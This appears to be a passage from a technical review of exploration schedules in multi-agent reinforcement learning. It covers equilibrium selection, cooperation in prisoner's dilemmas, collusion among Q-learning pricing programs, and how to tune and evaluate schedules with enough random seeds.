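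The first rule was log-linear learning, in which one agent at a time revises its action by sampling from a softmax over its rewards, given the others' current actions. As the temperature fell slowly towards zero, the agents increasingly settled on hare. Theory predicts this, because log-linear learning with vanishing noise selects the joint action with the highest potential. In the one-stage stag hunt above, the potential can be set to 1 for two stags, 1.5 for two hares and 0 otherwise, so the rule selects two hares even though their reward is lower. With a shared reward, the potential is the reward, so the same rule would favour the best joint action, even the one with a reward of 11 in the climbing game.

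The second rule, developed by Marden and colleagues, makes exploration depend on whether an agent is content. Let η be small and scale the rewards to be at most 1. A content agent repeats its action, except that with probability η^c it tries another. A discontent agent chooses at random. After any change in the joint action, or if it was already discontent, an agent becomes content with probability η^(1 − r), where r is its latest reward, and is otherwise discontent. At η = 0.01, an agent with a reward of 1 always becomes content, but one with a reward of 0.5 does so only 10% of the time. Agents with low rewards therefore keep searching, while those with high rewards repeat their actions. With this rule, the agents increasingly settled on stag.

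The guarantee applies only in the long run as η approaches zero, and Zhang, Zardini and colleagues do not establish how fast the agents converge. Experiments also become rarer in larger teams, because the constant c must be at least the number of agents. At η = 0.1, a content agent experiments on at most 1% of steps in a team of two and at most one step in ten billion in a team of ten.

Other parts of the learning rule also affect selection. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, keep ε fixed and change only how far agents move their values towards newly learned ones at each policy update. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this changes how often the agents reach the cooperative equilibrium. Smaller steps can favour either cooperation or defection, depending on the payoffs, the discount factor and ε. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and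 Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds a similar effect for attitudes to risk. Past a threshold, noisy learning in a large population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium even when the other is safer in the worst case.

### How much exploration guarantees a single outcome

Since the outcome can depend on starting points and timing, a designer might want enough exploration to leave only one equilibrium. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, prove that smooth Q-learning converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium in any game with N agents if every agent's temperature is above

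I · (N − 1)

where I is the largest change in the reward of any action that one other agent can cause by switching. In the stag hunt, I is 3, because a partner that leaves the stag reduces the reward from 3 to 0. The theorem therefore guarantees a single equilibrium above a temperature of 3, although 0.363 is enough. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In a small coordination game for language-model agents, *DICE* (2026) also found the change from three equilibria to one at a temperature well below its theoretical bound, at about 0.261.

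Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, estimate the critical temperature itself for randomly generated games. For p players, their formula is

T_crit ≈ (1 + Γ) · √(e(p − 1))

where e ≈ 2.718 and Γ is the correlation between different players' payoffs. It is 0 for unrelated payoffs and 1 for a shared reward. The exploration needed for a unique equilibrium therefore rises with the number of players and with how well their payoffs align. In large groups, a shared reward requires about twice the temperature of a zero-sum game, in which the players' payoffs always add up to zero.

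The result assumes that payoffs are random draws from a normal distribution, the number of actions goes to infinity, all players have the same temperature, and learning follows the continuous equation with exact expected rewards. Because the payoffs are random, a typical game doesn't have the carefully placed penalties of the climbing game. Chan and colleagues derive a stability condition with methods from statistical physics, then read the simple formula off its numerical solutions for large p, without proving it. They simulated games with two, three and five players, using 40 random games per setting and 100 starting points per game. The simulations broadly matched the theory, although the predicted temperature tended to be too high, especially when payoffs were almost unrelated.

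The formula also uses a rescaled temperature. An action's expected reward is an average over the other players' possible combinations of actions. With N actions each, there are N^(p − 1) combinations, so the averages for different actions become more alike as players are added. The appendix to *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* explains that the temperature has to be rescaled for this reason. Dividing T_crit by √(N^(p − 1)) converts it back to ordinary payoff units. The table does this for a shared reward, ten actions per player and payoffs with a standard deviation of 1. Its numbers are only rough because it uses the formula outside the limits it is meant for.

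| Players | Critical temperature, rescaled | Critical temperature, payoff units |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.0003 |

In payoff units, the critical temperature falls steeply as the team grows, but it rises relative to the differences between actions, which means that players in larger teams have to behave more randomly. A designer who reads the result as "raise the softmax temperature for larger teams" could therefore change it in the wrong direction. For unrelated payoffs, the equations of Chan and colleagues imply that, with p players, the logarithms of a player's action probabilities have a standard deviation of about 1/√(p − 1) at the critical temperature. With two players, an action one standard deviation above average is then about seven times as likely as one the same distance below. With ten players, it is only about twice as likely.

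In many tasks, each agent interacts with only a few others. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which each agent's reward is the sum of its rewards from games with its neighbours. It shows that the exploration needed for convergence depends mainly on the average number of neighbours, not on the total number of agents. In one game, a temperature below 2 was enough for more than 150 agents to converge if each pair was connected with probability 0.05. When the probability was 0.75, learning could fail to converge with only 25 agents. Part of this effect again comes from the scale of the rewards, because an agent with more neighbours adds up more of them. If every agent has d neighbours and receives the average reward instead of the sum, the paper's bound on the exploration needed no longer depends on d.

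### Reliable convergence against precise coordination

More exploration makes the outcome more predictable but can also make it worse. Hussain and colleagues measured total payoffs in 35 random games with five players and again with seven. On average, payoffs fell as the temperature rose, though not in every game. Leonte and colleagues prefer low exploration because the quantal response equilibrium then lies closer to a Nash equilibrium.

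The conflict is sharpest when success requires everyone, as in the joining game, where joining pays 1 if all n agents join and −1 otherwise. If each agent joins with probability x, the equilibrium condition for smooth Q-learning is

ln(x / (1 − x)) = (2x^(n − 1) − 1) / δ

As in the stag hunt, the equilibrium in which nearly everyone joins exists only below a critical temperature. The table's third column comes from solving this equation numerically, and the second column comes from applying the theorem of Hussain and colleagues with I = 2.

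| Agents | Theorem guarantees one equilibrium above | Joining collapses above | Chance that an agent stays out just before the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.28 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.22 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 18 | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 38 | 0.155 | 0.44% |
| 50 | 98 | 0.13 | 0.15% |

As the team grows, the guarantee requires more exploration, but joint success is possible only with less. For ten agents, the two thresholds differ by a factor of 100. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, though, and in this game a single equilibrium remains as soon as the temperature δ exceeds the value in the third column. Above that value, the agents converge reliably, but the equilibrium in which they join no longer exists. At δ = 0.2, ten agents converge from any starting point, and each then joins less than 1% of the time.

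Cooling slowly from a high temperature doesn't help, because the agents then continue to stay out as the temperature falls. Even at a constant δ of 0.1, ten agents with equal probabilities reach the better equilibrium only if they join at least 95% of the time from the beginning.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the critical temperature could be a reasonable choice, because it is the lowest that guarantees a unique equilibrium and so avoids the worst equilibria. This makes sense if a designer knows nothing about the game and mainly fears a bad outcome. In the joining game, however, that temperature would rule out the only good equilibrium. They leave the best exploration rate an open question and note that a designer could instead look for the rate that maximises the total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off player.

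## Schedules when interests partly conflict

When agents share a reward, a better schedule is one that earns more of it, but agents with separate rewards can coordinate well and still reach a bad outcome. They may settle on defecting against each other, or on an arrangement that benefits them and harms others, as when two sellers learn to keep prices high at their customers' expense. A designer therefore has to decide which outcome the schedule should favour before working out how much exploration leads to it.

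Much of the research uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns an agent more reward whatever its partner does, but both agents get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. In a single round, an agent with accurate value estimates defects. Agents can learn to cooperate only if defecting reduces their later rewards, for example because partners retaliate, the environment deteriorates or others refuse to play with them. Exploration affects each of these consequences differently.

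### Cooperation on a grid with one shared network

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a 30×30 grid whose opposite edges are joined. At every step, each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and receives the average payoff. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1 + D, and the cooperator gets −D. Defecting therefore raises an agent's payoff by exactly D at that step, whatever its neighbours do. The researchers varied D from 0.10 to 0.40.

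All 900 agents use the same deep Q-network, whose input is the last action of the agent and of each of its four neighbours. The agents choose actions by softmax, at a common temperature that falls linearly over the 95,000 training steps. Learning then stops, and the researchers measure how often the agents cooperate over another 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1. Each result is an average over 30 random seeds.

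Weng and Lee compare schedules using B, the average temperature during the first half of the decay. With a linear decay, B is three quarters of the starting temperature plus one quarter of the final one. Because the decay lasts for all of training, the experiment doesn't test heavy early exploration followed by a long period at a low temperature.

Cooperation fell steadily as B or D rose. At D = 0.25, it stayed relatively high until B reached about 0.2, then declined. The same happened with 1,600 and 2,500 agents. Changing the network's size, the replay memory, the discount factor, the loss function or the optimiser shifted the level of cooperation but never removed the decline.

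The gap between the two action values also shrank towards zero as B rose, while the values stayed within a normal range. Weng and Lee conclude that learning is stable but settles on nearly equal values for cooperating and defecting. They measure the gap's absolute value, which doesn't show which action the network prefers. If the gap were zero, agents would cooperate half the time in the final test. A gap of only 0.14 in favour of defecting would reduce that to 20%.

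They also report that cooperation declines when the agents act greedily after training, but they set the temperature to 1 for this test. At that temperature, an agent still picks an action rated 0.25 lower 44% of the time, so the test as described provides little evidence about greedy behaviour.

### Separate networks, extra inputs and other connections

To test whether sharing one network causes the decline, Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90 and gave each group its own network. For each B, they found the largest D at which cooperation stayed above a set level. With one network, this limit fell steadily as exploration increased, but with ten it fell at first and then partly recovered at high B.

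This is weak evidence that separate networks protect cooperation, because the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with. The researchers had to set the level at 15% for them, compared with 55% for the shared network. At the test temperature of 0.1, agents that rate defecting 0.17 higher than cooperating still cooperate 15% of the time by chance. The recovery at high B could therefore come from smaller value gaps rather than from learned cooperation.

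In another test, the shared network received extra inputs:

- **The current temperature:** Cooperation improved modestly at low and intermediate B but fell below the original level at high B.
- **Training progress:** Cooperation improved a lot within a narrow range of intermediate B, then dropped sharply.
- **Both:** Cooperation stayed stable and even rose slightly with B.

The inputs resemble replay fingerprints, which help a network tell old samples from new ones, but old samples are hardly a problem here. With 900 agents, a memory of 90,000 samples covers only 100 steps, and the temperature barely changes in that time. It is also unclear why both inputs together worked so much better than the temperature alone, since the temperature already shows how far training has progressed within a run.

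Cooperation declined in nearly the same way on the grid, in a network divided into modules and in a random network, as long as every agent had exactly four neighbours. Cooperation was low at every B only in small-world networks, where a few links connect distant agents. The paper's abstract instead attributes this result to random networks.

Weng and Lee argue that incentives can't explain the decline, because cooperation falls even when the payoffs stay the same. However, exploration changes the incentives too. Suppose that an agent's cooperation makes each neighbour more likely to cooperate at the next step, by p compared with defecting. A neighbour's cooperation is worth 1 + D to the agent. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, and ignoring later effects, cooperating pays if

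0.99 · p · (1 + D) > D

At D = 0.25, cooperating is the better choice only if p is above 0.20. Suppose the neighbours rate cooperating 0.2 higher than defecting if the agent has just cooperated, and 0.2 lower if it has just defected. At a temperature of 0.2, p is 0.46, so the agent does better by cooperating. At a temperature of 1, p is 0.10, because the neighbours choose too randomly to reliably reward cooperation or punish defection. Defecting is then the better choice, and a network that learns to defect has learned correctly. The experiments don't separate this explanation from interference within the shared network, and both may contribute.

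### When defecting damages the environment

Exploration can also help agents cooperate. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents in an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. Each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner loses 1. If either agent defects, the environment becomes degraded and both agents get nothing until it recovers, which happens with probability 0.05 per step, or after 20 steps on average. The discount factor is 0.9.

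Each agent's learning includes an entropy bonus with a constant weight η, which acts like a constant softmax temperature. Let z be the logarithm of the agent's probability of cooperating divided by its probability of defecting, and let G be how much more cooperating is currently worth than defecting. In suitable units of time, the preference changes according to

dz/dt = G − ηz

Without exploration, η is 0 and the preference z grows as long as one action is worth more, so the effect of past advantages never fades. With exploration, the preference fades unless a difference in value sustains it, and it settles at z = G/η.

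At η = 1.5, two agents that always defect move step by step to cooperation. At first, neither agent can save the environment by cooperating alone, so it would only lose 1 by cooperating, and G is −1. This supports a preference of only −0.67, which means cooperating 34% of the time. When both agents cooperate that often, cooperating has a fair chance of keeping the environment prosperous, and G rises to −0.56. This supports 41% cooperation, which raises G to −0.33, and the rise continues in this way. Once both agents cooperate more than 48% of the time, cooperating is the better action, and they go on to cooperate almost always.

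Geng and colleagues show the learning dynamics for four values of η. Solving the equation for two agents with the same policy gives the stable outcomes below.

| η | Probability of cooperating in the prosperous state | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 or nearly 1 | Defect or cooperate, depending on where they start |
| 1.5 | nearly 1 | Cooperate from any starting point |
| 3 | 0.52 or nearly 1 | Act almost at random or cooperate, depending on where they start |
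| 5.5 | 0.51 | Act almost at random |

Intermediate exploration removes the outcome in which agents mostly defect, but too much exploration also weakens the preference for cooperating. At η = 1.5, agents hardly ever defect by accident because, once both cooperate, cooperating is worth about 24 more than defecting.

The range that guarantees cooperation is fairly narrow, from about 0.89 to 1.96, and it depends on the payoffs. It exists only if cooperating is the better action against a partner that cooperates half the time. Otherwise, two agents that start below 50% cooperation stay below it at any η. With these settings, cooperating is better by only 0.1. If the cost of cooperating were 1.08 instead of 1, that advantage would disappear, and no amount of exploration would guarantee cooperation.

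Geng and colleagues kept exploration constant, but their equation also predicts the effect of a slow decay. Starting at η = 5.5, the agents would act almost at random until η fell to about 1.96, then move to cooperation and keep cooperating as η fell to zero. In the stag hunt under smooth Q-learning, a similar decay leads to the safe, less profitable equilibrium, because hunting hare is better against a random partner, whereas here cooperating is better.

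Constant exploration also made learning settle in a game of pure conflict. In a two-state version of matching pennies, agents that didn't explore kept cycling through policies, and their behaviour became chaotic when they weighted future rewards heavily. At η = 0.1, they converged on choosing heads half the time. The researchers prove that without exploration, no equilibrium in which every action keeps a positive probability can attract all nearby policies.

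### Why the two results differ

The two studies of the prisoner's dilemma differ in several ways at once.

| | Weng and Lee | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 900, each with four neighbours | 2 |
| Action values | One network for all agents, trained on samples | Separate for each agent, and exact in the analysis |
| Exploration | Falls throughout training | Constant |
| What agents observe | Recent actions | The state of the environment |
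| Later cost of defecting | Neighbours may respond by defecting | The environment degrades |

The amount of exploration doesn't explain the difference by itself. On the grid, cooperation began to fall at a B of 0.2, which was 0.8 times the immediate gain from defecting. In the two-agent game, exploration helped at a level of 1.5, which was 1.5 times the immediate gain from defecting in that game.

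The last row of the table probably matters most, although neither study tested this by changing one feature at a time. On the grid, only the neighbours can punish a defector, and they do so less reliably the more they explore. In the two-agent game, a fixed rule penalises every defection, so exploration can't weaken the punishment. Exploration helps there because each agent's random cooperation makes cooperating more worthwhile for the other. On this reading, both results follow the pattern seen in coordination games, where heavy exploration favours whatever works best against an unpredictable partner, which is defecting on the grid and, by a small margin, cooperating in the two-agent game.

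Two other differences could contribute. The shared network learns from noisy samples of 900 agents' experience, while the analysis of the two-agent game assumes that each agent's value estimates adjust much faster than its policy. A decaying temperature can also leave a network with values it learned when all the agents acted more randomly. Running the two-agent game with a shared network, or adding a degradable environment to the grid, would help separate these explanations.

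### Choosing whom to play with

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) lets agents avoid picking defectors as partners. In each round, every agent sees the others' last actions, picks one of them and plays a prisoner's dilemma with it. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Agents can't refuse to play when picked. Each agent uses separate networks for choosing partners and for playing, with fixed exploration rates of 0.1 and 0.05 respectively.

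Agents that the researchers paired at random quickly learned to defect and never stopped. Agents that could choose their partners went through four phases:

1. At first, they hadn't learned to choose well, so nobody gained from a good reputation and nearly everyone defected.
2. From about episode 2,500, they picked partners that had just cooperated and exploited them. Cooperators now played more often than defectors.
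3. From about episode 5,000, agents began to defect against exploiters and to cooperate with cooperators.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most agents copied their partner's last action, a strategy known as tit-for-tat, and most games ended in mutual cooperation.

With more exploration, the agents went through these phases faster but cooperated less in the end. With less exploration, they didn't reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. Anastassacos and colleagues explain that trying a different action helps cooperation while everyone is defecting but harms it once everyone is cooperating.

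The harm can spread from one agent to the next. In a society of 20 agents, the agents play 20 games per round and so make 40 choices. At an exploration rate of 0.05, about one of these choices is an accidental defection. Other agents then see whoever made it as a defector and may defect in response, which makes them look like defectors too. Because agents remember only the last action, they can't tell an accident or a justified punishment from exploitation.

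These results suggest exploring more until cooperation appears and less afterwards, but Anastassacos and colleagues didn't test a decaying rate or report separate effects for the two networks. Agents might be able to explore less in play while continuing to try new partners, since choosing a poor partner doesn't damage an agent's own reputation.

### Algorithms that set prices

Two sellers of similar products face a version of the same dilemma. Each can win customers by charging slightly less than the other, but both earn more if neither does. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program chooses from 15 prices and sees both prices from the previous period. Its table therefore has 225 situations with 15 actions each, or 3,375 entries. The exploration rate decays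 exponentially, without a floor:

ε_t = e^(−βt)

The parameter β sets the speed of the decay. The researchers chose its range by estimating how often the programs would visit each table entry through random choices alone.

| β | ε halves every | ε reaches 0.05 after | Random visits per table entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 35,000 periods | 150,000 periods | about 4 |
| 0.00001 | 69,000 periods | 300,000 periods | about 8 |
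| 0.000004 | 173,000 periods | 750,000 periods | about 20 |

They measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit per seller after learning, π_N the profit under ordinary competition and π_M the profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly. A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means perfect collusion.

The gain was between 70% and 90% for all 10,000 combinations of β and learning rate, so within this range the speed of the decay made little difference to profits. Profits tended to be highest when exploration decayed slowly and the learning rate was low, but fell when either the decay rate or the learning rate became too low. The speed of the decay had a larger effect on whether the programs found the best response to their rival's strategy, which they often failed to do when the decay was fast. In the main experiment, with β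 = 0.000004 and a learning rate of 0.15, both programs found it in about half of the sessions. The average loss from imperfect responses was only 0.2%.

Economists define collusion by a scheme of rewards and punishments that keeps prices up, so high prices alone don't prove it. To look for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival responded by cutting its own price, and both usually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the profits of the program that made it. Punishment can't work when programs give no weight to the future or can't remember past prices, and in those cases the profit gains were small.

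Exploration probably also affects how the programs punish price cuts. They never learned to punish a cut forever, although this is the standard strategy in theoretical work on collusion. The researchers point out that under this strategy, a random price cut would eventually have started a long price war, lasting until further joint exploration ended it. Programs that learn while their rivals explore therefore need a strategy that can recover from accidental price cuts.

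An exploration decay that suits two sellers is too fast for three, because each seller's value table grows from 3,375 entries to about 50,000. Adding a third seller without changing the decay rate β cut the profit gain from 85% to 64%. When the researchers slowed the decay and lowered the learning rate, the profit gain rose to almost 75%. More sellers do make collusion harder, but part of the drop came from keeping the schedule unchanged.

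### High prices from poor exploration

Programs may also charge high prices because they haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. Abada and Lambin (2020) argue this in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of programs that trade stored electricity. The programs quickly made decisions that looked collusive, but the researchers showed that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call such outcomes spurious collusion. They note that prices sometimes end up high even in markets where genuine collusion is impossible, and examine how the rate and type of exploration contribute.

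Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025, revised November 2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that sellers using ordinary Q-learning can keep prices high without any threat of punishment. In their model, sellers explore by softmax for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest estimated value. Suppose all estimates start at zero and every seller charges the same high price throughout the exploration phase. The estimate for that price rises above zero because it earns a profit, while the estimates for lower prices stay at zero because nobody has tried them. When exploration ends, every seller keeps charging the high price.

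The same argument works for the competitive price, so the random choices made during exploration decide which price becomes permanent. The theorem shows that sellers can get stuck this way, but not how often, because the proof gives only a lower limit on the probability, based on this one sequence of events. With two sellers and 15 prices, the chance that both pick a given price in the first period is 1 in 225, and every further period of exploration makes the full sequence less likely.

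This mechanism also probably doesn't explain the results of Calvano and colleagues' main experiment. Each table entry gets about 20 random visits, after which its starting value accounts for about 3% of the estimate. The programs had therefore tried undercutting many times, and their responses to price cuts show that undercutting was unprofitable. The criticism is stronger for runs in which exploration decays quickly, because entries get about four random visits and best responses are less common.

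*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also supports the view that the collusion is genuine. It reports that high profits and punishment of price cuts persisted when hyperparameters changed by more than a factor of ten. The paper points out that charging high prices unconditionally can't be an equilibrium, because a rival could exploit it by undercutting.

Too much lasting exploration has the opposite effect. According to the overview *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning programs with sufficiently large ε-greedy exploration don't collude at all. Programs can thus reach high prices because they explore too little to discover undercutting, or because they explore enough to learn how to punish it and then become predictable. A regulator who sees only the prices can't tell these cases apart. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*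 (2024) likewise warns against treating all high algorithmic prices as collusion, since prices are collusive only if the joint behaviour of several firms keeps them high.

### Would competing sellers choose to stop exploring?

In most of these experiments, both sellers use the same decay, and only profits after learning count. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, asked what schedule competing designers would choose. In their market, prices run from 0 to 6 and the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Each designer picks a learning rate, a discount factor and a constant exploration rate of up to 0.5, with ten options for each. They simulated each of the one million pairs of designs 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time, and counted profits from every round, so the total reflects losses from exploration.

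Carissimo and colleagues found a single pair of designs from which neither designer could gain by switching. In that pair, both sellers explore at ε = 0.278, with a learning rate of 0.12 and a discount factor of 0.22. Each seller departs from its best-rated price in 24% of rounds, and prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. The researchers conclude that decaying exploration isn't a sensible choice for a competitor, so stable high prices are a sign that designers have coordinated their algorithms.

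The simulations only partly support this conclusion. All 1,000 listed designs keep exploration constant, so none of them tests a decay. A constant rate of zero did poorly, but a program that never explores is very different from one that explores first and stops later. The simulations also use a low discount factor of 0.22, so a loss in the next period counts for less than a quarter as much as an equal gain now, and punishment has little effect. Carissimo and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know which algorithms companies use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing.

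A company could avoid losing money on bad prices during exploration by training its program in a simulator and switching exploration off before using it. But what a program learns with one rival may not work with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals and set ε to 0, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The programs could recover without random exploration because they kept updating their values, which lowered the ratings of actions that no longer worked.

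Randomness in when sellers update their prices can also disrupt collusion, without any change to the exploration schedule. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) varies how often sellers update their prices at the same time, from always to only by chance. Programs that don't remember past prices can collude only if they raise their prices together, and they stopped doing so when their updates were mostly independent. The paper suggests that adding noise to update timing could reduce collusion. It also finds that collusion is more likely when a program can react to its competitor's current price.

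## Testing a schedule and recognising its failures

How much exploration a team can tolerate depends on payoffs that the designer rarely knows before training, so the designer has to choose a schedule through trial runs. For example, a team might have ten agents that share a reward and have ten actions each. Each episode lasts 50 steps, and each run has a budget of 2 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

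### A first schedule

Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, tuned six value-based methods on a task in which agents divide jobs among themselves. They tried exploration decays lasting 20% and 40% of training. With three agents and 2 million training steps, they chose 20% (400,000 steps) for every method. In larger versions of the task, they chose 40% in six of ten cases. A decay of 400,000 steps is a sensible first guess, but a shorter one might do better, since they tried nothing below 20%.

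The common floor of 0.05 will do for the first run. The table shows what a linear decay from 1 to 0.05 over 400,000 steps means for ten agents.

| Step | ε | Global exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 200,000 | 0.53 | 99.9% |
| 300,000 | 0.29 | 97% |
| 350,000 | 0.17 | 84% |
| 380,000 | 0.10 | 64% |
| 400,000 onwards | 0.05 | 40% |

Although ε falls linearly, global exploration stays above 90% until about step 334,000. Teammates are therefore fairly predictable only in the last sixth of the decay.

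A floor of 0.01 would reduce global exploration at the end from 40% to 10%. In the joining game, the highest floor at which ten agents keep joining depends strongly on the penalty for a failed attempt, so a designer who doesn't know that penalty should try both floors.

### Six schedules, tuned equally

Combining three annealing lengths (100,000, 400,000 and 800,000 steps) with two floors (0.05 and 0.01) gives six schedules. If a better plan needs three particular agents to leave their greedy actions at the same time, the team can expect to try it about 25 times during the shortest decay, 100 times during the middle one and 200 times during the longest. In the rest of the run, it can expect to try the plan less than once at either floor.

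A designer who also wants to compare algorithms has to give each one the same six schedules and the same search over other settings. When Hu and colleagues did this for QMIX and its successors, QMIX averaged 94.9% on the harder tasks. Three later value-based variants, whose papers had reported beating QMIX, averaged between 90.5% and 92.7%. Tuning also changed the ranking of algorithms in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), a much larger single-agent study of learning from fixed datasets.

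*Certifying cooperation* (2026) is a good example of equal tuning effort. Each of five algorithms got 75 trials in each of three settings, with four random seeds per trial. The tuning runs lasted 150,000 or 400,000 steps, while the final runs were allowed a million. Shorter tuning runs are risky for an exploration schedule, because a 100,000-step decay takes up two thirds of the shortest tuning run but only a tenth of the final one. Tuning runs for the six schedules should therefore last the full 2 million steps.

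Four seeds for each of the six schedules make 24 runs, which is enough to drop the worst schedules but not to measure how good the winner is. If all six schedules are equally good and the win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of the six four-run averages can be expected to exceed the true win rate by about 13 points through luck alone. A second round should use ten new seeds for each of the best two schedules and ignore the first-round scores. The two rounds together take 44 runs, or 88 million steps per algorithm.

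### What to record

Training episodes almost never show how the team plays when every agent acts greedily, and they usually understate how well it does. At ε = 0.05, the probability that ten agents complete a 50-step episode without any exploratory draw is 0.95^500, or about 7 in a trillion. Some exploratory draws select the greedy action, but even if we count only draws that change an action, an episode without one occurs about once in 10 billion. In the joining game, ten agents that all favour joining average a return of 0.55 at ε = 0.05, compared with 1 without exploration. Training return also makes an ε floor of 0.01 look better than one of 0.05 when the greedy policies are identical.

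The designer therefore needs separate test episodes at ε = 0. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) recommends 32 of them every 10,000 steps, which here adds 320,000 steps, or 16%, to each run. If the true win rate is 50%, the estimate from 32 episodes has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The protocol's final score uses 320 episodes, which reduces the error to 3 points, but it tests the best policy from any point in training. That would hide a late collapse, so a test of schedules should also score the last policy.

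Testing a team both at the schedule's lowest exploration rate and with no exploration shows whether it depends on random moves. In the predator–prey study by Atif and colleagues, trained predators met the definition of coordination in two of 24 combinations on the small grid when 10% of their moves were random, and in none when they always took their best moves.

A designer can measure how often a network update changes the greedy action by running the old and new networks on the same stored observations. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states for a standard deep Q-learning agent playing Atari games. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, it still changed in about 5% of states.

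If ten agents with separate networks each changed their greedy action in 5% of situations, at least one would change in 40% of them, the same share in which at least one would explore at ε = 0.05. Lowering the floor on ε to 0.01 would then leave much of the disturbance in place. These numbers come from single-agent games, though, and agents that share a network won't change independently. If the greedy action keeps changing while the test return holds steady, the agents may be switching between equally good actions.

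A test of a schedule should count both the opportunities for the rewarding joint action and the attempts at it. Cardei and colleagues do this in a foraging game where some food takes several agents to load. They record a synchronisation failure when enough agents are next to the food to load it but too few choose to. If opportunities are common but attempts are rare, the agents aren't exploring the right action or have learned to avoid it. The agents first have to learn how to reach these opportunities if they are rare.

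*Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, 2025) tracked a similar measure in 50 episodes every 200,000 steps. At that interval, a designer would miss an entire 100,000-step decay, so measuring every 10,000 steps is safer. If the designer doesn't know the rewarding joint action in advance, they can look for candidates in a log of the joint actions from the highest-scoring episodes.

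These counts can reveal differences that don't show up in the return. Cardei and colleagues compared 276 pairs of methods on their job-sharing task. In 121 pairs, the two methods' returns were within 1% of each other. In 31 of those, one method's agents chose the same job at least twice as often as the other's.

### How many seeds are enough?

To detect a difference Δ between two schedules with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, a designer needs about 15.7 · σ²/Δ² runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this formula to a σ of 5 points, which gives 16 runs per configuration to detect a 5-point gain and 99 to detect a 2-point gain.

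Multi-agent results can vary far more. On the StarCraft map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, *GRASP* (2026) reports a win rate of 78% for its own method and 62% for the next best, with standard deviations of 36 and 35 points over three seeds. With that much variation, confirming a 16-point gap would take about 70 runs per method. Ten runs per method could reliably detect only gaps of about 44 points or more.

A few runs can also agree by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained each method with 20 seeds. On average, the 95% confidence interval shrank from about 90% of the mean score at two seeds to 22% at five. But on two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first runs happened to be similar.

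Ten seeds are a reasonable minimum. Gorsane and colleagues recommend that number, and *GARDEN* (2026) used the same ten seeds for every condition in its cooperative tasks. Using the same seeds for each schedule helps most when the seed also sets the map, because every schedule is then tested on the same maps.

An average can mislead if each run either finds the good joint action or misses it, so the designer should also report how many runs succeeded. If two schedules were equally good, a gap at least as large as 7 successes in 10 runs against 3 in 10 would still arise by chance about 18% of the time. For 8 against 2, the probability is about 2%.

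### Benchmarks that are too easy

A schedule can't show an advantage on a task that every schedule solves. In their review of 75 papers, Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best win rates were at or near 100% on most of the 14 most popular StarCraft maps. After tuning, QMIX alone reached at least 90% on all 15 maps that Hu and colleagues tried. Such maps can still show which schedule helps agents learn faster, but they are of little use for judging which leads to better coordination.

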